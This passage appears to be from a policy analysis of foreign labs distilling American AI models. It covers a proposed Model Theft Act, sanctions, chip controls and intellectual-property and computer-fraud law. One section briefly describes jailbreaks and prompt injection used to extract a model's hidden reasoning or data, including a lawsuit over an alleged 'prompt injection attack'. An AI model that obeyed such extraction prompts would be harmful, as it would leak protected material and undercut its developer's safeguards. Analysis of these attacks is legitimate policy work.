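Someone can meet the last condition without deceiving anyone. A professor in Toronto who pays for GPT under her own name and trains a small competing model on its answers may have carried out an attack, depending on OpenAI's terms. That would make her an "entity of concern", because the bill applies this label to any foreign person who conducts an attack, as well as to everyone located in China or Russia. An American company that did the same thing would not qualify, so the bill wouldn't cover xAI, even though Elon Musk has testified that it partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

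Officials could infer a lab's purpose without seeing its training data. The evidence could be the volume and timing of its queries, a focus on particular skills, coordinated accounts, or a match with the development schedule of another model. Anthropic used similar clues to attribute the MiniMax campaign. But a foreign software company that tests American models heavily before launching its own product would leave some of the same traces, and the bill sets no standard of proof for distinguishing such testing from distillation.

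The bill defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly provides accounts to people whom a developer's location limits would otherwise block. Because everyone in China counts as an entity of concern, a proxy service that sells only to students in Shanghai fits the definition even if none of the students distills a model. The bill exempts services that only disguise users' locations so that those users can use the internet for free expression.

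This part of the bill has a gap, however, because it would require the government to identify only those providers that are themselves entities of concern. Hong Kong operators would qualify, since the bill treats Hong Kong as part of China. An independent operator in Singapore, the other main center for these networks, might not qualify unless someone in China controlled it or it extracted answers itself. Americans who rent out their accounts also fall outside the definition.

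### From the assessment to the penalties

The government would have 180 days to determine who has attacked American models, who runs the proxy networks and which foreign governments have helped. It would also have to count, as far as possible, the attempted attacks over the previous two years and assess their economic and security consequences. Within 210 days of enactment, it would have to send Congress an unclassified report, with a classified annex if necessary, followed by annual updates for three years.

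If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the assessment would be due on June 30 and the report on July 30. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, so it could have another one out by then.

The bill calls for reports on the consequences of distillation. It doesn't directly ask how much each lab relies on it, although Just Security expects the reports to show this. Officials could estimate the consequences badly, or simply assert them, without working out what the distilled data added to a model.

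The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of individuals and companies that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Being listed would not in itself carry a penalty. The list would not include proxy operators that only sold accounts.

The penalties come from two existing systems. By day 210, the End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that decides who goes on the Entity List, would have to vote on adding the attackers, the proxy operators and any affiliates they own at least half of. But the text as introduced requires this vote only for attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. Read literally, it wouldn't require a vote over this spring's campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, unless Alibaba mounted another one. This may be a deliberate second chance or a drafting mistake. The committee could still list Alibaba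 under its current powers.

The bill would also allow, but never require, the president to impose blocking sanctions under IEEPA for attacks before or after the assessment. Food, medicine, humanitarian aid and American intelligence work would be exempt.

### The proposed amendments, and where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on April 22. According to IAPS, the committee also adopted an amendment from Huizenga that moved the assessment from the State Department to Commerce. Unanimous votes on China policy are fairly common, and this one came before most of the public criticism of the text.

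Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to making federal sanctions depend on terms of service, which differ between companies and change often. She would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would clearly exclude the professor in Toronto. She would also explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing, and have the government publish a summary of the evidence behind each name on the public list. Without that summary, a company could be listed because of a competitor's account logs that it can't see or answer.

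IAPS wants to make the bill tougher. Its amendments would bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exceptions for research and national security. They would also require updated reports at least once a year for five years, instead of annually for three. Another amendment would treat extraction as connected to trade-secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a separate law.

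Under the bill's definitions, the agency ban would cover every model from a company based in China, whether or not the company had distilled anything. Congress may have good security reasons for such a ban, but they have little to do with distillation.

The bill's last confirmed step is the committee vote. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the whole bill to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, and a coalition letter published by FDD Action supported the effort. MeriTalk reports that the House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 to 206, while senators were stalled on their own version. It isn't clear whether the House version included Huizenga's amendment, since the Rules Committee lets only some amendments reach the floor. If the Model Theft Act hasn't passed in some form when the current Congress ends on January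 3, its sponsors will have to start again.

### Has Washington carried out its July threat?

On July 21, five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would look into whether Chinese models were stolen. "We have the ability to sanction them," he told Fox Business. He wrote in a post the next day, quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026), that covert, industrial-scale distillation amounting to intellectual property theft could lead to sanctions and Entity List designations.

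MeriTalk reports that Bessent also told Fox "we" were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. That would be much better evidence than anything else the government has offered, but officials don't appear to have published the tests. He may have used "watermarks" loosely, for instance to describe a Chinese model that calls itself Claude, which can happen when ordinary web text containing Claude's answers ends up in training data.

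The threat has not led to any known listing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the United States had put no company on the Entity List over distillation as of mid-October, and there is no sign of a listing since. The September advisory named six companies but imposed no penalties.

The government had also been cautious before the threat. In June it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog's copy of a news story. That same month, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies with alleged links to China's military, though not as a punishment for distillation. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that this list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and doesn't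 freeze assets or work like the Entity List.

The administration's most forceful step since July has been the chip rule, which BIS (2026) said was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore did get tougher with Chinese AI companies, but by limiting their access to chips. BIS presented the rule as closing a way around existing chip restrictions and didn't mention distillation in its announcement.

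### Chip controls and distillation

FDD Action (2026) describes distillation as a loophole that lets China get around chip controls by learning from American models instead of training its own from scratch. IAPS agrees, but adds that distillers still need chips to collect data at scale and build competing models with it. It therefore wants the Commerce Department to consider the risk of distillation when deciding which chips and chipmaking machines China can buy.

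Some invented figures show how chip controls and distillation interact. If a lab has 100 units of computing power and distillation makes each one go four times as far, the lab can do work that would otherwise take 400. A chip rule that halves its computing power would reduce this to 200. Stopping distillation alone would reduce it to 100, and doing both would reduce it to 50. A factor of four fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation cuts the computing needed for broad ability by several times. If the true factor were 1.2, the chip rule would matter far more than stopping distillation.

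The first reports of delays support the case for using both chip controls and safeguards against distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter said it missed that date partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

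This evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and big models are often late for ordinary reasons. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters while using 750 billion. So the controls may delay large models while encouraging labs to build more efficient ones. Still, Z.AI spent almost two years on the Entity List without any obvious harm to its release schedule, and technical defenses that American companies had introduced for their own reasons reportedly slowed it down.

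### The case for escalating in steps

The Just Security article argues that private defenses can't change the labs' incentives, because the labs gain a great deal and risk very little. It proposes first putting the responsible labs on the Entity List. If they continued, the government would impose partial sanctions under IEEPA and then full blocking sanctions, with further measures against the proxy operators.

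This plan relies heavily on the threat of sanctions. He prefers the bill's optional sanctions to automatic ones because the president could delay them, make them conditional, or drop them in exchange for concessions. If a lab gave up its false accounts and made commitments that the United States could verify, the president could decline to escalate.

It would be hard to verify that a lab had stopped distilling. Anthropic can see whether a known network of accounts is still active, but not whether the lab has switched to one that is harder to detect or started buying other people's conversations with Claude. A lab would have to open its training data to inspectors to prove that it had stopped, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government seems likely to allow that.

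The plan also depends on labs believing the threat. If distillation saves a lab $100 million and sanctions would cost it $500 million, the threat deters the lab only if the lab thinks the chance of sanctions is above 20 percent. Since July, the government has accused six companies by name and apparently punished none of them. A lab looking at that record would probably put the chance well below 20 percent.

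The threat is also weaker against some labs than others. Alibaba sells goods around the world and has many American investors, so blocking sanctions would hurt it badly, but they would also hurt those investors and American merchants. A small lab with few assets or customers outside China has less to lose, especially if it already assumes it will never get American chips legally.

Even successful action against a few labs wouldn't remove the capabilities they had already spread to others. Just Security cites an analysis of how other Chinese labs adopt techniques from published papers and open-weight models. A company could learn from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 without ever using Claude, and a sanction on Moonshot wouldn't affect that company.

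### What sanctions would cost Americans

Adding Chinese labs to the Entity List would mostly spare the American companies that use their open models, despite critics' warnings that punishing the labs would hurt those companies. The list restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they get from it. An American startup could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it would need to be careful about sending Moonshot unpublished software.

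Blocking sanctions on Moonshot would be a serious problem for startups that use its models. A startup that paid Moonshot for its API would have to stop. One that had already downloaded K3 would keep the file, but its lawyers would have to work out whether relying on Moonshot's license counted as dealing with Moonshot. The Treasury could settle that question by issuing a general license, a permission that covers everyone in a stated situation.

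The startups might also have a defense in IEEPA itself, which doesn't let the president restrict trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether model weights count as informational materials is an open question. If they do, sanctions could stop payments to Moonshot without stopping anyone from downloading its models for free.

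Losing access to Chinese models could be expensive. DW quotes a claim that the best models cost 10 to 20 times as much as Chinese ones that are only slightly worse. At that ratio, a startup that spends $5,000 a month on a Chinese model would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for the same work, or accept worse results from a cheaper American model. DW also reports that Trump has threatened to block American access to Chinese models altogether. Beijing might restrict access first, since Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that China is considering limits on foreign access to some of its top AI technology.

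### How China could respond

After Bessent's threat, China's Ministry of Commerce promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also called the American approach "AI hegemony". Governments often make such threats without doing much, but Beijing has recently responded to even fairly mild American listings.

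Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon updated its list in June, China restricted exports to certain American companies and limited their access to government contracts. In the summer, the United States blacklisted 43 Chinese entities over forced labor. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that within days, China barred people and organizations in the country from dealing with seven American entities, six of them for allegedly supporting the forced-labor sanctions. Retaliation can therefore fall on companies other than the AI companies that asked for protection.

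Both governments are also holding other penalties in reserve. On November 9, China extended by two months its suspension of trade and investment bans on certain American companies (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026) and of export controls on 16 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The United States is keeping its affiliates rule suspended for the same two months, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes as part of the truce.

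Many listings over distillation before January 10 could put all of this at risk, and the administration might decide that the truce matters more than the listings.

### How these tools compare with duties on companies

| Measure | Speed | Reach abroad | Burden on Americans | Evidence needed | Prevents or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | New rules take months, and the effect builds slowly | Wide, but smuggling and rentals weaken it | Lost chip sales and checks on customers | None about distillation | Prevents some training, not the collecting |
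| Entity List | Days, if the agencies agree | Wide for goods and software; probably not API access | Moderate: screening of buyers | Low, and often secret | Mostly punishes |
| Blocking sanctions | Days, if the president chooses | Very wide, through banks | High for users and business partners of the lab | Low in law; secret evidence is common | Punishes, and may deter |
| Government limits on access to a model | Days | Everywhere the model is sold | Very high if the model goes offline | None about a particular customer | Prevents, while it lasts |
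| Duties on developers, clouds and resellers | Months or years to pass; quick to act afterward | Only through American sellers | Checks and false alarms for honest customers | Enough to act on an account | Mostly prevents |

The low standard of evidence lets the government act quickly, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. A programmer whom Anthropic bans by mistake can appeal or switch to GPT, while a company that the government mistakenly puts on the Entity List may lose suppliers and banks worldwide. The reviewing agencies can add a company to the list by majority vote, but they must vote unanimously to remove it.

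Punishment also comes after the lab has its data. If Commerce had listed Alibaba the day after Anthropic's letter in June, Alibaba would still have kept the answers from 28.8 million exchanges. The benefit of listing it would be to discourage future campaigns by Alibaba or other labs.

The proxy networks may be a better first target than the labs. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst of China policy, would punish the fraud but not the distillation, and Maldonado wants Congress to draw the same line. A proxy operator that sells accounts under forged names has plainly committed fraud, whatever its customers do with the answers, so the government wouldn't have to prove that anyone trained a model on them. American startups don't build products on a proxy's software, so sanctions would do them little harm. Proxy operators also need foreign phone numbers, payment services and suppliers outside China, and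 some of those providers would drop a sanctioned customer.

Proxy operators could reopen under new names, as their accounts already do, so the government would have to keep adding names to the list. Listing them would still raise their costs, and each new network would have to win back its customers. Just Security proposes dealing with the labs first and the proxies later. Starting with the proxies would do less damage if the government made a mistake, and it could begin before anyone settles how much distillation helps the labs.

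## Would intellectual-property and computer-fraud law work better?

A developer that sues a lab has to prove its case in court, where the lab can respond, while the government can sanction a lab on secret evidence. If the developer wins, it can get damages or an order for the lab to stop. As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued a foreign lab over distillation. Anthropic took its complaint about Alibaba to the Senate instead.

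Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how a lab got access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. Developers therefore have stronger claims about the false accounts than about the model's answers, although they most want to protect the answers.

### Copyright and patents

To win a copyright case, a developer must own the copyright in something the lab copied. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* (Hulse, Newby and colleagues) finds nothing that clearly qualifies. The lab never sees the developer's training code. Its model may have a completely different design from the developer's, and the model consists of numbers, while copyright protects expression.

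That leaves the model's answers, but American copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of the result. If the prompts did involve enough creative work to qualify, the author would be the distiller rather than the lab.

Developers can't base a copyright claim on the money they spent either. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that hard work alone earns a copyright. The paper also compares distillation to reverse engineering, which courts have allowed when a company studied a rival's software to learn how it worked. That comparison assumes lawful access, which a lab using thousands of false accounts doesn't have. But the fraud doesn't make the model's answers copyrightable, because they still have no human author.

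Patents protect how an invention works, so they fit AI better. A patent holder has to show only that somebody used the invention without permission, not that they copied it. Hulse and colleagues suggest patenting the process of collecting outputs from a new kind of teacher model and training a student model on them. The patent could also cover the student model as the product of that process, and a watermark could help prove where the model came from. They cite a study in which about four out of five patent holders who won infringement verdicts against competitors got permanent injunctions.

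Getting a useful patent is harder than this suggests. Guan notes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that such patents seldom survive the rules against patenting abstract ideas or the requirement to explain an invention fully. That explanation is public, so the developer would have to tell its rivals how the teacher works. A US patent on a process also generally doesn't cover work done abroad, such as training in Hangzhou. Federal law restricts importing products made by a patented process, but in 2003 an appeals court limited that rule to manufactured goods and excluded information, so a downloaded model may not be covered.

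A patent on the student model itself would apply to anyone who used the model in the United States. The easiest party to sue would then be an American startup that had downloaded Kimi K3 in good faith. This is theoretical so far because, as Sokhansanj points out, the frontier developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

### Are a model's answers a trade secret?

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company must show that its information is valuable because others don't know it and that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the information wrongfully, for instance by getting it through "improper means". The act counts misrepresentation as improper, so false accounts are good evidence of improper means. But the act expressly permits reverse engineering.

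Trade-secret claims are difficult mainly because ordinary answers from Claude or GPT aren't secret. Anyone with an account can get them, and customers may publish them. Maldonado says model outputs aren't trade secrets.

The best precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife kept a database of life-insurance quotes, which anyone could look up for free on its website. Competitors used automated software to collect millions of quotes and offered them through a rival service. According to Proskauer's *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2020), the court agreed in the first appeal that the database was a trade secret. Looking up quotes by hand would generally have been lawful, but scraping a large part of the database could be improper.

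In 2024 the same court upheld a judgment against the competitors. According to Proskauer, the court relied on the fact that they had taken enough of the database to threaten Compulife's business. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* reports that the trial court had awarded compensatory and punitive damages.

A developer could argue by analogy with Compulife that 28.8 million answers taken together aren't public, even though any single answer is. But Compulife's secret was a database of the same quotes that the scrapers took. Someone who copies 40 million quotes from a database of 50 million has 80 percent of the secret. A lab with 40 million answers from Claude has none of Claude's parameters, and those answers aren't a measurable share of anything, because Claude can produce an unlimited number of them. Sokhansanj adds that Compulife also accused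 its competitors of copying its code. He considers a trade-secret claim over ordinary distillation very unlikely to succeed.

IAPS argues that a model's capabilities, extracted in bulk, may meet the legal definition of a trade secret, but concedes that this would be a "novel interpretation". Michael Ng, a lawyer at Kobre & Kim, says developers are "not powerless" even when their models' outputs are widely accessible (Kobre & Kim, *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation*, 2026). Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* notes that no court has settled the question.

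### What hidden reasoning changes

Sokhansanj acknowledged in July that the case would be different if distillers were getting a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw "no evidence" that they were. Some evidence has appeared since then. In September OpenAI described operators who got its model to reproduce protected reasoning, and Anthropic changed its API because of similar attempts on Claude.

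ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, describes another Anthropic disclosure from September. It attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation that targeted the reasoning of two Claude models. The US agencies' September advisory also alleges that labs extracted reasoning, though "reasoning" could mean a skill visible in ordinary answers rather than the hidden text. OpenAI's account is the most useful because it describes extraction of the protected text itself.

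If a developer can prove that this happened, its trade-secret claim becomes much stronger. Customers normally see only a summary of the reasoning or an encrypted block, so the full text is secret, unlike the answers. Encryption is clearly a protective measure. The text also has commercial value, since reasoning traces can help a student model far more than answers alone. *Compulife* also becomes a closer precedent, because a lab that collects a million hidden traces has taken the secret text itself.

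The claim would still cover only part of what distillers collect. Anthropic began hiding Claude's full reasoning with Claude 4, so a lab that copied the reasoning of an earlier model took something any customer could see. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Claude was composing new text in response, which may resemble the hidden reasoning without revealing it. A court would have to decide whether the lab had the hidden reasoning or newly composed text, and only the developer has the original to compare.

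Nobody knows whether a court would count jailbreaking, wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions, as an improper means in itself. A lab could call it reverse engineering. *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* might have answered this question. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, OpenEvidence sued Pathway, a Canadian company, in February 2025 for trade-secret misappropriation and breach of contract. It accused Pathway of extracting data from its AI with a "prompt injection attack", a prompt designed to override a model's instructions. This is probably the unnamed case in which, according to Sokhansanj, observers found the jailbreaking claim highly questionable and the parties settled before a court ruled on it.

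A developer with a strong claim to a secret could still struggle to prove what the lab did with it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how a plaintiff can connect a particular stolen file to a particular ability in a trained model when the people who build such models can't fully explain them. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees. That case wasn't about distillation, and a developer with logs of a lab's requests would have better evidence that the lab acquired something. Wrongful acquisition is enough for liability, but large damages would usually depend on showing that the secret improved the lab's model.

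### Breach of contract

A contract claim does not depend on who owns a model's answers. If a lab accepted terms that forbid training a competing model and then trained one, it broke those terms. Sokhansanj expects distillation to breach many providers' terms, as do Hulse and colleagues.

The developer still has to show that the lab was a party to the contract. Moonshot would be a party if one of its engineers clicked "accept" on its behalf. If the lab bought access from a proxy network in Hong Kong, the network accepted the terms and the lab may never have seen them. Variant's *License to Distill* describes another possibility, in which an ordinary Claude user sells records of the model's work, for example through a browser plug-in. The user may have breached Anthropic's terms, but the buyer never agreed to them. Anthropic could sue the buyer for inducing the breach, but it would have to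 prove that the buyer knew about the terms.

A defendant might also argue that federal copyright law overrides contract claims about copying text. Anthropic made this argument when Reddit sued it for taking users' posts to train Claude. Crowell's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* reports that a federal court in California rejected the argument and sent the case back to state court. That ruling would help Anthropic sue a distiller. But in 2024 another judge in the same district dismissed similar claims by the social network X against a data-scraping company, so the question isn't settled.

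The size of the damages is less certain than the breach. The unpaid fees for Claude's answers would be small, so to recover a large sum Anthropic would have to show which sales it lost because of the breach. Suppose a Chinese model took $100 million in business from Claude. If experts estimated that it would have taken $90 million without the distilled data, they would attribute $10 million of the loss to the breach. If they estimated $40 million, they would attribute $60 million. Researchers can't yet choose between such estimates with confidence.

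A court can also order a company to stop breaking a contract. Hulse and colleagues think a court could do this when money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, but they don't know whether it would go as far as banning the student model. If the lab has published the weights, a ban on the lab wouldn't remove copies others have downloaded.

Trespass to chattels, the old law against interfering with someone's belongings, is a weaker alternative. In 2000, a court applied it to automated visits to eBay's website. But it generally requires harm to the computer's performance or availability, and an account that sends 26 requests a day doesn't slow Anthropic's servers.

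### When does a false account become computer fraud?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, to obtain information. A developer therefore doesn't have to own its model's answers or keep them secret to rely on the act. Sokhansanj considers it a more promising basis for legal action than trade-secret law.

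The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a law-enforcement database for a license plate in return for money. His job allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled for him 6 to 3, holding that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*). The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's broader reading would have made liability depend on limits in terms of service and similar policies.

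A lab that opens an account honestly and then trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks its contract but probably doesn't violate the CFAA. A later case suggests that using a false identity may change that.

Guy Cuomo helped run a business that charged about $90 per debtor to tell people collecting debts where the debtors worked. In *USA v. Cuomo*, Judge Kearse (2025) describes how Cuomo and his colleagues got this information from New York State. They opened accounts on the state's website, which required only a name and a working email address. They then started unemployment applications in the debtors' names and entered their Social Security numbers, which let them see the debtors' employment records. When the state blocked their office's internet address, they disguised it.

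Cuomo argued that he hadn't entered without authorization because anyone could open an account. The appeals court disagreed because the records were on a computer behind the public website, and the request for a Social Security number was a technical gate that he had passed by pretending to be someone else. It upheld his 45-month sentence, including 24 months for identity theft. Kearse noted that the Supreme Court had left open whether limits in a contract or policy can also count as gates, and she didn't need to decide that.

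Signing up for Claude with an invented name and a new email address is like the step anyone could complete on New York's website. Paying a stranger to pass a live identity check is more like entering another person's Social Security number. The comparison is imperfect because New York was protecting private records about particular people, while Claude gives the same kinds of answers to every customer. But a developer that uses real identity checks clearly has a better case than one that asks only for an email address.

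Banning a user also strengthens a computer-fraud case. In December 2025 another appeals court considered the case of a woman who kept reading a board member's email after quitting her job at a charity. Judge Ambro (2025) wrote in *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* that her access remained authorized until the charity took some step to revoke it, and that her resignation wasn't enough. The court threw out the conviction of a friend who had helped her, with one judge dissenting. Ambro contrasted the case with one in which former employees committed a crime by borrowing a colleague's login after their employer had canceled theirs.

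These rulings concern employees, so a court might treat customers differently. If it treated them the same way, a developer could strengthen its case by denying a lab permission in writing. For example, Anthropic could ban 300 accounts it had traced to a lab and notify the lab that nobody working for it may use Claude. If the lab then opened 300 more accounts, it could hardly argue that it thought it had permission.

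| How the lab gets the answers | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| An honest account, used against the terms | Probably no violation, after *Van Buren* |
| An account under an invented name, with no identity check and no earlier ban | Unclear |
| An identity check passed by pretending to be someone else | Fairly strong case, by analogy with *Cuomo* |
| New accounts after a ban and a written notice | Strong case, if the developer can show who opened them |
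| Stolen API keys | Strong case |
| Records bought from another customer | Weak case against the lab, which never used the developer's computers |

ClawBeat's summary also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. If prosecutors can prove that, they can bring ordinary fraud charges without settling whether distillation is theft.

Developers can sue under the CFAA too, if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. But the act's definition of loss mainly covers the cost of responding to an intrusion and repairing the damage. A developer might recover $3 million it spent investigating a campaign, but it would have much more trouble recovering $300 million in lost sales.

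### Suing a lab in China

A developer could probably sue a Chinese lab in an American court, since the lab's requests reached American companies. Collecting evidence would be harder, because the best proof of distillation is the lab's training data, and Chinese law restricts handing data stored in China to foreign courts. If the lab ignored the suit, the developer might win by default but struggle to collect any money, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. The developer would need to find property the lab owns outside China. Alibaba has plenty, but a small lab may have almost none.

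American trade-secret law applies abroad if someone in the United States did something to further the misappropriation. In 2024 an appeals court used this rule to let Motorola recover damages for worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, because Hytera had marketed its products at American trade shows. But Motorola could prove that former employees had taken its source code to Hytera, which is much clearer evidence than a student model's resemblance to its teacher. Motorola sued in 2017, and the case was still going on seven years later.

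Criminal cases face similar problems. Maldonado thinks large networks of false accounts probably violate the CFAA, but notes that the United States often can't enforce criminal law against people in China, even when it can identify them. An indictment could still make it risky for senior researchers to travel to countries that might extradite them.

Proxy networks are easier targets because they depend on businesses outside China. Microsoft sued resellers of stolen access to OpenAI's models in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website they used. Americans who rent out verified accounts are even easier to sue or prosecute. The Model Theft Act's definition of a proxy operator excludes them, so contract and fraud law could fill a gap in the bill.

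A lawsuit would also test the developers' claims in public. Anthropic would have to produce the records behind its accusations, and a lab that defended itself could challenge them. That would help outsiders judge the evidence, but developers may have held off from suing partly because they would have to reveal some of their detection methods and answer questions about their own training data.

### Sanctions for trade-secret theft

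The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, lets the government punish foreign trade-secret theft without a lawsuit. According to IAPS, the president must identify foreign people and organizations that knowingly engaged in significant theft of Americans' trade secrets or benefited from it. The theft must have contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security or economic stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. The act also covers anyone who provided significant financial, material or technological support, which IAPS thinks could include proxy networks and resellers.

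Once the president identifies an organization, the act requires at least five of 12 listed sanctions. The options include freezing its American property, adding it to the Entity List, barring large loans from American banks and excluding it from federal contracts. The choice greatly affects the severity, because a ban on federal contracts would barely affect a lab in Hangzhou, while a freeze could cut it off from much of the world's banking system. The act requires full blocking sanctions on individuals, so a lab's founder could face harsher sanctions than the lab.

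The government first used the act on February 24, 2026. IAPS regards this as a useful precedent and wants officials to consider designating DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. But the act requires trade-secret theft, and the earlier designations don't settle whether distillation qualifies. The president wouldn't have to prove theft to a jury, but officials would still need to identify a plausible secret. A model's hidden reasoning is the best candidate, and its ordinary answers are a poor one.

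One of IAPS's proposed amendments to the Model Theft Act would get around this difficulty by having Congress treat extraction as connected to trade-secret theft. The president can already impose blocking sanctions under emergency powers, so the amendment would mainly make sanctions mandatory once officials had identified a distiller. Under the Model Theft Act alone, officials could choose not to act. Mandatory sanctions might make the threat more believable to the labs, but they would also make it harder to offer Beijing sanctions relief in exchange for concessions.

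### Should developers own what their models say?

Sokhansanj objects that calling distillation trade-secret theft would begin to turn a model's answers into property. He worries that a definition written for espionage and sanctions would spread to private lawsuits. That could happen easily, because federal criminal law and the Defend Trade Secrets Act share one definition of a trade secret. If Congress expanded it to include a model's answers, an American developer could immediately use it to sue an American startup. Congress could limit the change to sanctions, but judges and later legislators might still follow its example.

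Property rights in a model's answers would affect many people who have never deceived a developer. Suppose a programmer publishes 500 solutions that she wrote with GPT's help, and a university trains a small model on them. The university has no contract with OpenAI and never used a false account, so OpenAI would have little basis today for a claim against it. If OpenAI owned the answers, the university might need a license and would have to work out which of the millions of pages in its training data came from GPT.

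Supporters of stronger rights reasonably argue that investors may fund less research if it costs billions of dollars and rivals can cheaply copy the results. Patents exist for this reason. Sokhansanj replies that the developers themselves learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing. In his view, allowing this while stopping others from learning from the developers' models would concentrate power over AI in a few companies.

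In 1996 the European Union created a similar right for databases, which let companies stop others from extracting large parts of a database, based on the money spent building it. When the European Commission reviewed the policy in 2005, it couldn't show that the right had led companies to produce more databases. Databases aren't AI models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a new right's benefits will outweigh its harms. A right in AI models' answers would also outlast the problem it was meant to solve and affect more people, since most critics of the labs are mainly concerned about deception by a few companies.

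### Security as a condition of winning

Trade-secret law gives developers a reason to improve their security, because their claim fails if they didn't take reasonable measures to protect the secret. Written Description (2025), a blog on intellectual-property law, explains that courts give great weight to passwords, other cybersecurity measures and terms of use. Some courts have also held that a company forfeits secrecy in software features that any user can plainly see if it releases them without a confidentiality agreement. A developer that might want to sue over hidden reasoning therefore has an incentive to encrypt it and forbid customers from extracting it. The CFAA cases similarly favor developers that check identities and tell banned users to stay out.

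Relying on lawsuits costs the government almost nothing, and developers can change their methods without waiting for a regulator. But lawsuits give developers little incentive to improve protection when the likely defendant is in China. Suppose better protection costs $20 million and raises the chance of winning a $200 million judgment from 10 percent to 30 percent. That increases the expected judgment by $40 million. If the developer expects to collect only a tenth of any judgment, the gain is $4 million, which is less than the protection costs. A fine for failing a legal duty to protect models would not depend on collecting from a foreign lab.

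The standard is also fairly easy to meet. A court considers whether the developer made a reasonable effort to protect a particular secret. Passwords and careful terms of use may be enough, even if 25,000 false accounts get through. The court doesn't consider whether more security would have prevented harm to the public, and it reviews the developer's efforts only if the developer sues. A direct duty could require the developer to look for coordinated accounts and report them, whether or not it planned to sue.

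Trade-secret law may also reward the wrong kind of security. It favors developers who hide more of a model's reasoning, which makes it harder for customers to catch an AI agent's mistakes. A duty to detect distillation campaigns wouldn't require developers to hide anything. But hiding reasoning doesn't get anyone wrongly banned, whereas developers who face fines for missing distillers might ban legitimate users too.

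Giving developers new property rights in their models' ordinary answers would reduce their incentive to prevent distillation themselves. A developer that wants a strong legal case now has to guard its model's reasoning, check its customers and revoke access when it finds abuse. If it automatically owned every answer, it could still sue after doing less of this.
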